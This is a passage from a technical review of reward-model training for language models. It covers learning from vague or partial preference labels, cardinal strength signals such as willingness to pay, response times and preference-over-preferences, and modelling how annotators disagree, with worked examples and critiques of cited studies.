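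Pukdee and colleagues also estimated the narrowed intervals by training ten networks from different starting points and taking the range of their predictions. The ranges were much smaller than the original intervals and shrank as the networks became smoother. This agrees with the theory, but ten similar networks probably don't cover everything the intervals allow, so the intervals may actually narrow less than these ranges suggest.

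### Sets of answers and the ambiguity degree

A partial label names a set of answers instead of a range of numbers. The usual likelihood adds up the probabilities of the candidates:

L = −log Σ P(k), over every answer k in the set.

With thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a gap of 1, "A is slightly better" has a probability of 24.5% and a tie 19.5%. The answer "slightly better or a tie" has their combined probability, 44%, and a loss of 0.82. Liu and Dietterich maximise the likelihood of candidate sets in this way in *A Conditional Multinomial Mixture Model for Superset Label Learning*. The formulas collected in *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2023) weight each candidate in proportion to its probability, which here gives 56% of the weight to "slightly better" and 44% to the tie.

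Adding up the probabilities is correct only under coarsening at random. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) makes the stronger assumption that all sets containing the right answer are equally common. If the possible answers are A, B and a tie, an annotator who should prefer A would be equally likely to say "A", "A or a tie" and "A or B, but not a tie". The last answer makes sense if the two responses give contradictory dates and the annotator doesn't know which is right, but it is unlikely to be as common as the others.

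The ambiguity degree of sets like these measures how often the same wrong answer appears alongside the right one. Suppose annotators say "slightly better or a tie" every time A is slightly better. The ambiguity degree is 1, because every set includes the wrong answer "tie". A model that predicts a tie for all these pairs always gives an answer within the set, so no amount of data labelled this way will correct it.

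If annotators leave out "tie" 10% of the time when it is wrong, the ambiguity degree is 0.9, and a wrong prediction of "tie" has a 10% chance of showing up as an error. *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* (Liu and Dietterich, 2014) proved that an ambiguity degree γ below 1 is enough for learning, provided that some model in the class is always right. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to 1/log(2/(1 + γ)). That is about 2.4 times as many examples as with exact labels when γ is 0.5, and about 13.5 times as many when γ is 0.9.

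Learning can still work when the ambiguity degree is 1. Liu and Dietterich point out that it does if no model in the class would confuse the two answers. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) has a case in which knowing how the sets arise solves the problem. If annotators say "tie" for real ties and "slightly better or a tie" only when A is slightly better, a developer who knows this can tell that the vague answer means "slightly better", though few developers would know their annotators' habits that well.

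### Picking the most plausible candidate

Superset learning compares the model's prediction with every candidate and keeps only the smallest loss, instead of summing over the candidates. Hüllermeier illustrates the reasoning with a straight line fitted to intervals. If the relationship really is linear, points within the intervals that lie almost on a line are more plausible than scattered ones, so the model can be used to estimate where in each interval the true value lies. When the candidates form an interval, this method gives the projection loss.

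*Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (Cabannes, Rudi and Bach, 2020) compares the infimum loss with averaging the loss over all candidates. One of its examples can be restated as a comparison between A and B. The true answer is "A is better". Mistaking it for a tie counts as an error of 1, and mistaking it for "B is better" counts as 2. Five eighths of annotators rule nothing out, and one eighth each answer "A is better", "A is better or a tie" and "not a tie".

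Averaging spreads each vague answer evenly over its candidates, which gives A 46% of the weight and the other two answers 27% each. The expected error is 0.73 for predicting a tie and 0.81 for predicting A, so averaging predicts a tie. Minimizing the worst-case error over the candidates also predicts a tie. Superset learning predicts A because it is the only answer that every set contains.

Cabannes and colleagues proved that superset learning finds the right answer when the sets for each input have only the true answer in common. They also tested it on two classification datasets whose labels they had artificially made vague. Superset learning did better than averaging when only the most common label was vague, and equally well when all labels were equally vague.

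The weakness is that a model's early guesses determine which candidate looks plausible. *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2020) warns that if training picks a wrong candidate at the start, it may keep optimising for that candidate until the end.

Take the two responses with contradictory dates. The annotator says "not a tie", A is in fact correct, and an untrained reward model happens to score B 0.1 higher. With tie thresholds at ±0.5, the three treatments have very different effects:

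| Treatment of "A or B" | Slope of the loss at a gap of −0.1 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both candidates | −0.02 | Moves the gap towards 0 |
| Summed likelihood | +0.015 | Widens B's lead slightly |
| Most plausible candidate | +0.60 | Widens B's lead quickly |

Superset learning pushes in the wrong direction about 40 times as hard as the summed likelihood does. Averaging ends at a gap of 0, which is a tie, the one answer the annotator ruled out. None of the treatments can find the correct date from this label, so the direction has to come from clearer answers on similar pairs.

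Lv and colleagues propose a gradual version:

1. Give all the candidates in a set equal weight and begin training.
2. Keep replacing each candidate's weight with the model's current probability for it, divided by the total for the set.

This method relies on networks learning frequent patterns first. The true answer is in every set and each wrong answer is missing from some, so the model should start to favor the true one. With the usual logarithmic loss, the updated weights push the model in nearly the same direction as the summed likelihood does. The method therefore avoids an abrupt early choice but can still reinforce a mistaken preference, especially if annotators often add the same wrong candidate.

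### Turning vague comparisons into bounds on the gap

Reward-model researchers have tested only the simplest of these ideas on human preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues treated each exact grade as an interval on the reward gap. No published study seems to have trained a reward model on ranges or sets that annotators themselves provided, so what follows is inference from work on regression and classification.

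"A is at least as good as B" could mean that the true gap is at least 0. The projection loss is then max(0, −Δ), and a reward model that gives every response the same score has zero loss. The minimax loss doesn't work here because the interval has no upper end, which makes the worst-case loss infinite. The answer could instead be a set containing a tie and every grade in A's favour. With tie thresholds at ±0.5, the summed likelihood gives the loss −log σ(Δ + 0.5). This is a margin loss with a negative margin, so it still favours wider gaps, but less strongly than the loss for a plain choice of A.

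The two readings differ most when people disagree. Suppose 75% of annotators say that A is at least as good and 25% say that B is. The projection loss gives a reward gap of 0, because a tie satisfies everyone. The summed likelihood gives 0.89, close to the 1.10 of a plain 75% preference. Theories that assume one true answer lead to the gap of 0, which would hide a real majority. For questions of taste, the summed likelihood seems the better choice.

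The answer "between slightly and clearly better" covers two neighbouring grades, "slightly better" and "better". With the thresholds used above, it means a perceived gap between 0.5 and 3, and the interval-censored loss is lowest at 1.75. But an annotator who hesitates between two grades may well have perceived a gap close to the border between them, at 1.5, and the combined interval would then be much too wide. Asking annotators for percentages avoids this, although they would have to predict other people's choices.

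Ranges for individual responses also imply a range for the difference. If A's rating is between l_A and u_A and B's is between l_B and u_B, then

l_A − u_B ≤ difference ≤ u_A − l_B.

If an annotator rates A from 4 to 5 and B from 2 to 3, the difference (A minus B) is between 1 and 3. If the ranges are 3 to 5 and 2 to 4, the difference is between −1 and 3, which doesn't establish that A is better. But the annotator may be sure that A is better and unsure only how strictly to mark. Both ratings would then move up or down together, and the difference would stay at 1. Subtracting the ranges loses this information, so it would be better to ask for a range on the difference directly.

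Narrowing intervals through smoothness is riskier for text than for the datasets that Pukdee and colleagues used. Changing one digit can make a correct explanation of leap years wrong, and a reward model that has to score similar texts alike might miss the error. Measuring distance by meaning would help, but the network has to learn which differences in meaning matter.

As a first test, a developer could replace some of the exact grades in HelpSteer3 with sets that contain them. This would show which loss recovers the most information, but not whether the sets people choose contain the grade they would have given if they had to pick one.

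### What the bounds leave open

Even perfectly reliable bounds may allow many different rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. For noise-free preferences, it finds the smallest and largest difference in reward between two options over all weights that fit the answers so far. The method requests a preference on a new pair only if those differences have opposite signs, meaning the earlier answers don't settle which option is better.

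Suppose a score is w times accuracy plus (1 − w) times brevity, with w between 0 and 1. If someone prefers a response that is one point more accurate and one point less brief than another, w must be above 0.5. A response that is two points more accurate and one point less brief than another must then also score higher, by anywhere from just over 0.5 to 2 points. If a response is one point more accurate and two points less brief, the difference in scores lies between −0.5 and 1, so either response could be better.

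The example fixes the scale by making the weights add up to 1. Preferences alone don't fix the scale, since doubling every score leaves all the winners the same. Ranges in rating points don't fix it either, because the conversion from rating points to reward is unknown. If a developer tried to learn this conversion with the projection loss, shrinking all the scores and bounds to zero would bring the loss to zero. Under ordered logit, scores and thresholds tend to grow instead.

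Under the Bradley-Terry model, repeated binary choices can provide the missing scale for converting rating points into reward. If 75% of people choose the higher-rated response when ratings differ by 2 points, those 2 points correspond to a reward gap of 1.10, or 0.55 per point. A stated difference of 1 to 3 points then becomes a reward gap of 0.55 to 1.65, provided that each point corresponds to the same reward gap everywhere on the rating scale.

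## Measuring how much better one response is

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a robotics thesis, points out that a choice between two options provides at most 1 bit of information. In 2021, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues let people give more information by moving a slider between two robot trajectories. A slider with eleven positions can carry up to 3.5 bits. But as with rating points, two steps may not mean twice as strong a preference as one, and two people may use the slider differently. Cardinal feedback, whose numbers measure the size of a difference, needs a unit that stays the same from one pair to the next.

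### Trading one prompt against another

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the need for such a unit by comparing a careful model with a polished one on three prompts. On one prompt, the careful model avoids a dangerous medical error that the polished model makes. On the other two, the polished model's answers are worded slightly better, so it wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, the careful model is far better.

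These sizes matter because a developer can't choose the best response to each prompt separately. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than at the start. Training had improved some pairs and worsened others without any information about which mattered more.

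### What comparisons within a prompt can't reveal

Whitfill and Slocum turn this into an impossibility theorem. They assume that a developer has consistent preferences over whole models. In particular, mixing two models with the same third model must not change which of the two the developer prefers. Preferences of this kind have the form

U(π) = Σ π(y|x)·r(x, y), summed over all prompts x and responses y,

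where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is how much the developer values that response. A prompt's importance is part of r.

The theorem concerns algorithms that see only which of two responses to the same prompt the developer prefers. No such algorithm can return the best available model for every possible set of preferences and every set of models to choose from. The proof is short:

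1. Take a careful model and a polished model that differ on only two prompts. The careful model is better on the medical prompt and the polished model is better on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on every prompt. One cares more about the medical prompt and prefers the careful model. The other cares more about wording and prefers the polished model.
3. Both developers give the same answer to every comparison, so an algorithm receives identical data from them and returns the same model.
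4. That model is the wrong choice for one of them.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since the two developers would agree on those too.

The theorem does not establish how often an algorithm will choose badly. If one model is better on every prompt, counting wins will identify it. The data lack any comparison across prompts, but a binary question can supply one, so the proof does not show that binary answers are inadequate in general. For example, the answer to "Would you rather fix the medical error or improve the wording?" would distinguish the two developers.

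The proof also assumes that people answer without noise. The theorem doesn't apply to the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes noise of the same size on every prompt. If the reward gap is 3 on the medical prompt and 0.5 on the other, people choose the better response 95% of the time on the medical prompt and 62% on the other. With enough judgments, a developer can recover both gaps in the same unit and weigh them against each other.

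Whitfill and Slocum object that the consistency of people's preferences is a poor measure of their importance. People agree almost unanimously both that fixing a typo improves a response and that accurate health information is better than dangerous misinformation, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two pairs about the same reward gap, even with unlimited data.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

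Their solution is to ask for a willingness to pay, the largest amount someone would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. At any higher price, the person would rather keep the money. If w is the stated amount, the reward model minimises

L = (Δ − w)².

The loss is lowest at Δ = w, so the best gap is finite even with a single answer. A DPO version replaces Δ with the usual difference in log-probability ratios. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the learned reward selects the best model, given accurate amounts for every prompt and pair of responses. The proof assumes that a dollar has the same value however much someone has already spent.

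When people disagree, the best gap is the average of the amounts they would pay. Suppose 75% of people would pay 20 cents for the full leap-year explanation and 25% would pay a dollar for the short one. Counting amounts for the short explanation as negative, the average is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10 cents, so the short explanation scores higher although most people prefer the full one. This may be what a developer wants if the minority really cares that much. But the average is sensitive to careless answers. A single answer of $30 for the short explanation would outweigh 99 answers of 20 cents for the full one.

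Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgments for their CardinalPrefs dataset from five labellers, who were undergraduates and freelancers. The conversations came from Anthropic's preference data and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The labellers estimated that stating an amount took them 6% to 10% longer than choosing a winner. One labeller valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another comparison, between two accurate explanations of the nuclear family, the value was 0.13.

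Labellers didn't actually pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which found that stated and paid amounts don't differ greatly. Even so, a medical answer is harder to value when someone else asked the question. Some of the valuations in the dataset don't use money, because the researchers also tried giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and having labellers value other improvements relative to it.

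People also differ in how much they value a dollar. To adjust for this, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. As with ratings, this works only if everyone judges similar items. If one labeller judges mostly medical questions and another mostly small talk, dividing makes the two sets look equally important, which removes the difference the amounts were meant to capture. Each pair in the training data has only one labeller, so two labellers' amounts for the same pair can't be compared. On a small separate set that labellers shared, they agreed about 67% of the time.

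Whitfill and Slocum say the Bradley-Terry model implies that the differences in quality between paired responses should follow a logistic distribution. The differences in the data are more concentrated in the middle and have thinner tails, which they take as evidence against the model. This is weak evidence at best, because the model assumes logistic noise in people's judgments of a single pair, which doesn't determine how the differences vary across pairs.

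They also compared a model trained with DPO on binary choices with one trained on stated amounts. On held-out pairs, the second model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower. This shows that the amounts contain some signal a model can learn. The comparison is unfair, though, because only the second model was trained to predict amounts. A rank correlation would at least not penalise DPO for using a different scale.

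### Do stated amounts lead to better models?

The most direct test used models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. For each prompt, labellers chose the better response and stated an amount for how much better it was, then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum used each loss to adjust a single number, the proportion in which the two models were mixed. Training on amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices.

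The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the reported success rates were 91.7% for the amounts and 33.3% for the choices. These add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller is indifferent, which implies that the labeller was indifferent in 12 cases. Of the other 36, the amounts gave the right answer in 32 and the choices in 4.

This is good evidence that amounts contain information that wins and losses don't. But the labellers had just priced each difference, and some may have added up their own numbers. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the measured advantage may be too large. Counting wins was also right five times out of six, even with only three prompts to average out differences in importance.

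Whitfill and Slocum simulated perfect judgments of how much better one response is than another. They scored pairs of responses with a reward model, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model either on the exact difference in score or, using DPO, only on which response scored higher. Training on exact differences raised the average reward by 50% more than DPO did, and in 2,000 steps it passed the level that DPO took over 14,000 steps to reach. They infer that exact differences would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them as simple preferences. This holds only if the differences are free of noise, and no labeller can supply such data.

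Finally, they trained the same Mistral model on CardinalPrefs itself. The first five rows give the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favoured the labeller's preferred response. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important each difference was and judged whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Choices (DPO) | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
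| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since amounts help on important pairs and hurt on style. However, both models did barely better than chance overall, so neither had learned much about the labellers' preferences. The style figures equal 6/9 and 5/9, so this category may contain as few as nine pairs, and the difference may come from one of them. The paper gives no error margins for the table.

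The results also depend heavily on the penalty strength β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, accuracy on all pairs was 65.0% after training on amounts and 50.0% after training on choices. At 0.25, both fell to 34.0%, well below chance. Training on amounts was never worse overall, but accuracy varies so much with β that it is hard to say how much it helps. On tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

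### Ordering preferences by strength

The ResponseRank method of Kaufmann and colleagues avoids asking for a number. It relies on clues such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A larger difference in value makes the evidence build up faster. But a response time also includes reading, and some people read slowly, so ResponseRank compares times only within groups:

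1. Group the comparisons so that times within a group are comparable, usually by annotator.
2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, and order the group from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of the list.
4. Treat each comparison's reward gap as its score in a Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the next item from those that remain. An item with score s is picked with probability e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all remaining items.
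5. Train the reward model to make the observed order as likely as possible.

Suppose an annotator decides one comparison quickly and another slowly, and the reward model gives them gaps of 2 and 1. The probability of the observed order is

e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49,

for a loss of 0.72. If the gaps are the other way round, the probability is only 0.22 and the loss is 1.53. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it doesn't matter to that loss which comparison has the larger gap. The anchor makes negative gaps unlikely.

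In a group with only one comparison, the loss becomes −log σ(Δ), so a developer can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal. But ResponseRank doesn't set the size of the gaps. For any single list, spreading the gaps further apart in the right order always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best, just as with a single binary choice.

### Measuring whether a model has learned sizes

Accuracy shows only whether a reward model picks the right winner. To measure how well it learns sizes, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation. It takes many random pairs of items and computes the correlation between the true and predicted differences, ignoring their signs:

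PDC = Corr(|u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)|),

where u is the true value of an item and û the predicted one. If the true differences are 1, 2 and 3 and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. It is 0 when the predicted sizes have no linear relationship to the true ones.

Doubling all the scores leaves the measure unchanged, which is reasonable for reinforcement learning because a developer can offset the doubling by doubling β. The measure also ignores signs, so a model that reverses every preference but gets the sizes right still scores 1. It should therefore be used alongside accuracy. For language models, both responses should also belong to the same prompt, since scores on different prompts have no common zero.

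The main obstacle is that the true values are known only in simulations. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its scores as the truth when testing models trained on parts of it. This measures how well a method recovers the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores from less data. Whitfill and Slocum dispute that those gaps reflect importance, and this test can't show whether they do.

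### ResponseRank in simulations and on real data

In small simulations, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model. Each full training set had 50 comparisons, split among five simulated annotators whose speeds differed widely. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Simulated annotators | Accuracy: Bradley-Terry | Accuracy: ResponseRank | PDC: Bradley-Terry | PDC: ResponseRank |
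|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Noisy choices and separate noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Bradley-Terry training learned a lot about how much better one response was than another from binary choices alone. Response times added the least under the drift-diffusion model, the most realistic of the three. They helped only when grouped by annotator. With all the times in one list, accuracy fell to 70–73%, below Bradley-Terry. The paper's text reports this version as slightly more accurate than Bradley-Terry, but its tables contradict that. Shuffling the times lowered accuracy further, to 67–69%.

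Kaufmann and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B reward models on MultiPref. For each pair, they took the direction of the preference from one of the four judgments, chosen at random, and tried several signals for its strength. The scores are from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and are averaged over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
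| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own grade, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did about five points worse than using no strength signal. Annotators in MultiPref also had to grade and justify their choices, which probably hid the time they took to decide. Even within one annotator's work, the correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.08. Longer texts took longer, but grouping by length as well didn't help.

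Agreement gave a clear improvement of 3.0 points. It matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs, but this doesn't save labour, because agreement requires four judgments per pair and the Bradley-Terry model used one. Giving the Bradley-Terry loss the same four judgments as a soft label changed its score by no more than half a point in either direction, so the benefit seems to come partly from ranking the pairs instead of assigning each one a target probability. The benefit also depends on a clean signal. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, ResponseRank scored below Bradley-Terry, although its score dropped less with lists of only two comparisons.

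The annotators' own grades added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. A third of the comparisons had no other comparison with a different grade to be ranked against, so ResponseRank treated them as ordinary binary choices.

ResponseRank was tested on four control tasks to see whether better reward models lead to better behaviour. A program supplied both the preferences and their exact strengths. Without added noise, ResponseRank led to a higher final reward on three of the four tasks, but each average covers only five runs and most of the differences were within the margin of error. On a swimming task, the average reward rose from 21 to 168, with a margin of error of about 200. The gains were most consistent on a task in which a car merges onto a highway.

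### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, such as "A over B" or "C over D". The two preferences can come from different prompts, so the answers provide the comparisons across prompts that the data in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem lacks.

Suppes and Winet showed in 1955 that, under suitable conditions, a complete ordering of differences determines the values up to their zero point and unit. A few comparisons determine much less. Knowing that the medical improvement is larger than either improvement in wording doesn't establish that it is larger than both together. Establishing that requires data with many differences of intermediate size.

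If Δ_s is the gap for the stronger preference and Δ_w the gap for the weaker one, the loss is

L = −log σ(Δ_s − Δ_w).

This is a margin loss whose margin comes from the model's current scores instead of a fixed table. If the stronger preference has a gap of 1 and the weaker one a gap of 1.5, the loss is 0.97, and training widens the stronger preference's gap. The method holds Δ_w constant during each update, because training could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker gap. For stability, it limits the margin to between 0 and 10 and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

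Chittepu and colleagues tested a DPO version on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated scores. They used the scores only to decide which preference was stronger. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. The win rate is against plain DPO, according to a reward model trained on the same dataset.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | n/a |
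| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the score difference | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Weight equal to the score difference | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Stronger preference, random matches | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| Stronger preference, balanced matches | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |

Only the stronger preference in each match affects the update, so with random matches, a preference stronger than 90% of the others gets about nine times as much training as one stronger than 10%. In balanced matches, every preference is the stronger one equally often. Balancing made the model much more accurate on weak preferences but less accurate on strong ones, and its responses were worse. This supports the idea that a developer should care more about large differences than about how many winners the model picks correctly.

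Whether the strength labels themselves produced the gains is less clear. In a robustness test, Chittepu and colleagues made labeling mistakes more likely when two preferences were similar in strength. At the highest noise level, the labels correctly ranked two preferences whose strengths differed by 2 points only 53% of the time. Random matches still achieved a win rate of 59%, compared with 56% at the lowest noise level. If nearly random labels work that well, much of the benefit probably comes from simply letting the margin vary.

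The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judge which preference was stronger, using 5,000 preferences from the same dataset. The win rate was 62.2% with these judgments and 56.9% with margins from the scores, but the RewardBench results were about equal. No people took part in either test, so it is still unknown how reliably annotators can compare the strengths of preferences. Each comparison involves two prompts and four responses.

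Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reduce the work slightly in *Comparing Comparisons*. Their annotators say which of two pairs is easier to tell apart, then pick a winner only in that pair. The researchers report faster learning in simulated control tasks and a more user-friendly process. For text, annotators would still have to read all four responses to decide which pair was easier.

### Clear differences and important ones

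The methods differ in what they ask of annotators and in what they take as a sign of strength.

| Signal | Extra effort | Main assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated amount | 6–10% more time, by the labellers' estimate | A dollar means the same on every prompt and, after rescaling, to every labeller | Good with three prompts, weak in full training |
| Response time | None | Faster choices mean larger differences | Helps in simulations, fails on MultiPref |
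| Agreement | Several annotators per pair | People agree more when the difference is larger | 3 points on RewardBench 2 |
| Stronger of two preferences | Two pairs to read for each answer | People can compare strengths across prompts | Higher win rates, but only with AI-generated labels |

Response time, agreement and judgments of which pair is easier to tell apart mainly show how clear a preference is, which can differ from how important it is. Annotators will quickly notice a spelling mistake and agree about it, but they may take minutes to find a dangerous dose in a long medical answer, and may disagree about it. A reward model that learned the size of its reward gaps from response times would treat the spelling mistake as the larger fault. These signals may still improve accuracy, since clear preferences are less likely to be errors, but they don't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection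 to the Bradley-Terry model.

Stated amounts and direct comparisons of strength do address importance, and a developer could check one against the other at little cost. Annotators would state how much each of two improvements, on different prompts, is worth, and a week later choose which improvement they would rather have. If they usually choose the one they valued more, the amounts can guide trade-offs between prompts. If they choose it little more than half the time, the amounts are mostly noise.

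## Predicting how far annotators will disagree

Suppose four annotators all call one pair of responses a tie, but on another pair, two say that A is much better and two say that B is much better. If the developer turns the answers into soft labels, both pairs average 0.5, and the reward model fits both best by giving A and B equal rewards. Reinforcement learning then leaves the odds of writing A rather than B unchanged. This is harmless for the tied pair, because users don't mind which response they get. For the divided pair, either response will disappoint half of the users, and the developer might prefer a language model that first asks what the user wants.

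A single score also hides disagreement when it ranks several responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry model that compares all responses equally often, and can give each one any score, ranks them by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others. Suppose half of people think A is the best of three explanations and half think it is the worst, while everyone prefers B to C. B wins 75% of its comparisons, A wins 50% and C wins 25%. A ranks second, just as it would if everyone preferred B to A and A to C.

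### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 samples left out of the public release because annotators disagreed too much. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and could call one slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, so the paper counts a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

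A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. The disagreement was strong in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

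These shares don't prove that tastes differ. Suppose four annotators have the same taste, but each picks the better response only 85% of the time, the rate that the three-day repeat test implied for "much better" pairs. They will disagree on 48% of pairs. The evidence that tastes differ comes from reading the responses. Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

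| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
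| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got answers of 356 and 53 words. In another, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model described itself as a server, and in the other it acted as one and printed a command prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects taste or unclear prompts, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of it. This is plausible, but the causes are the researchers' interpretation of why other people disagreed. Most pairs differ in length, so length is an easy explanation to give. The three labellers agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for a pair (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Errors also contribute to almost a quarter of HelpSteer2's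 disagreements, and in those cases one side may have missed the mistake.

### Giving each response a mean and a variance

Ordinary reward models don't detect these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, 1.34 on strongly divided pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties. It therefore scored divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties. Training on every annotator's answer instead of the majority's didn't fix this. The problem was the network's failure to recognise from the text which pairs would divide people, not really the loss. If it had recognised them, it would have scored them like ties.

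Their alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each response:

1. The network reads a prompt and a response and predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each annotator's reward for the response is a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of σ².
2. An annotator's reward for A minus the same annotator's reward for B then follows a normal distribution too, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for the fact that someone who likes A will probably like a similar B. In training, ρ is the share of annotators who called a tie, times a constant between 0 and 1.
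3. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 means that A is slightly better, and anything above 1.5 means that A is significantly better. The negative side works the same way for B. The area under the bell curve in each interval is the probability of that answer.
4. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p is the share of annotators who gave an answer and q is the predicted probability. It is zero when the two distributions match.

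The table shows the model's predictions for two pairs with equal means. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.3 for one pair and 3 for the other.

| Answer | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A is significantly better | 0% | 31% |
| A is slightly better | 5% | 13% |
| Tie | 90% | 13% |
| B is slightly better | 5% | 13% |
| B is significantly better | 0% | 31% |

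Both pairs have a mean gap of 0, but the model now distinguishes indifference from disagreement. Unlike ordered logit, which learns the boundaries between answers and gives every pair the same amount of noise, this model uses boundaries set by hand and learns the noise for each pair.

One bell curve still can't describe every kind of disagreement. Suppose 80% of people find A slightly better and 20% find B significantly better. A curve narrow enough to put 80% of people in the "slightly better" interval leaves almost nobody on B's side.

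A classifier over the five rating levels doesn't have this limitation. For each response, it predicts what share of annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues train it with the same kind of loss. To pick the better response, they compare average predicted ratings. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiply the predicted shares of 1s and 5s, which gives 0.25 if the classifier predicts half the annotators to give a 1 and half a 5, and 0 if it predicts everyone to give a 3. Training the classifier requires ratings of single responses, so they could train it only on HelpSteer2.

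The earlier mean-and-variance model, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, learns only from winners. When A wins, its loss is

L = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

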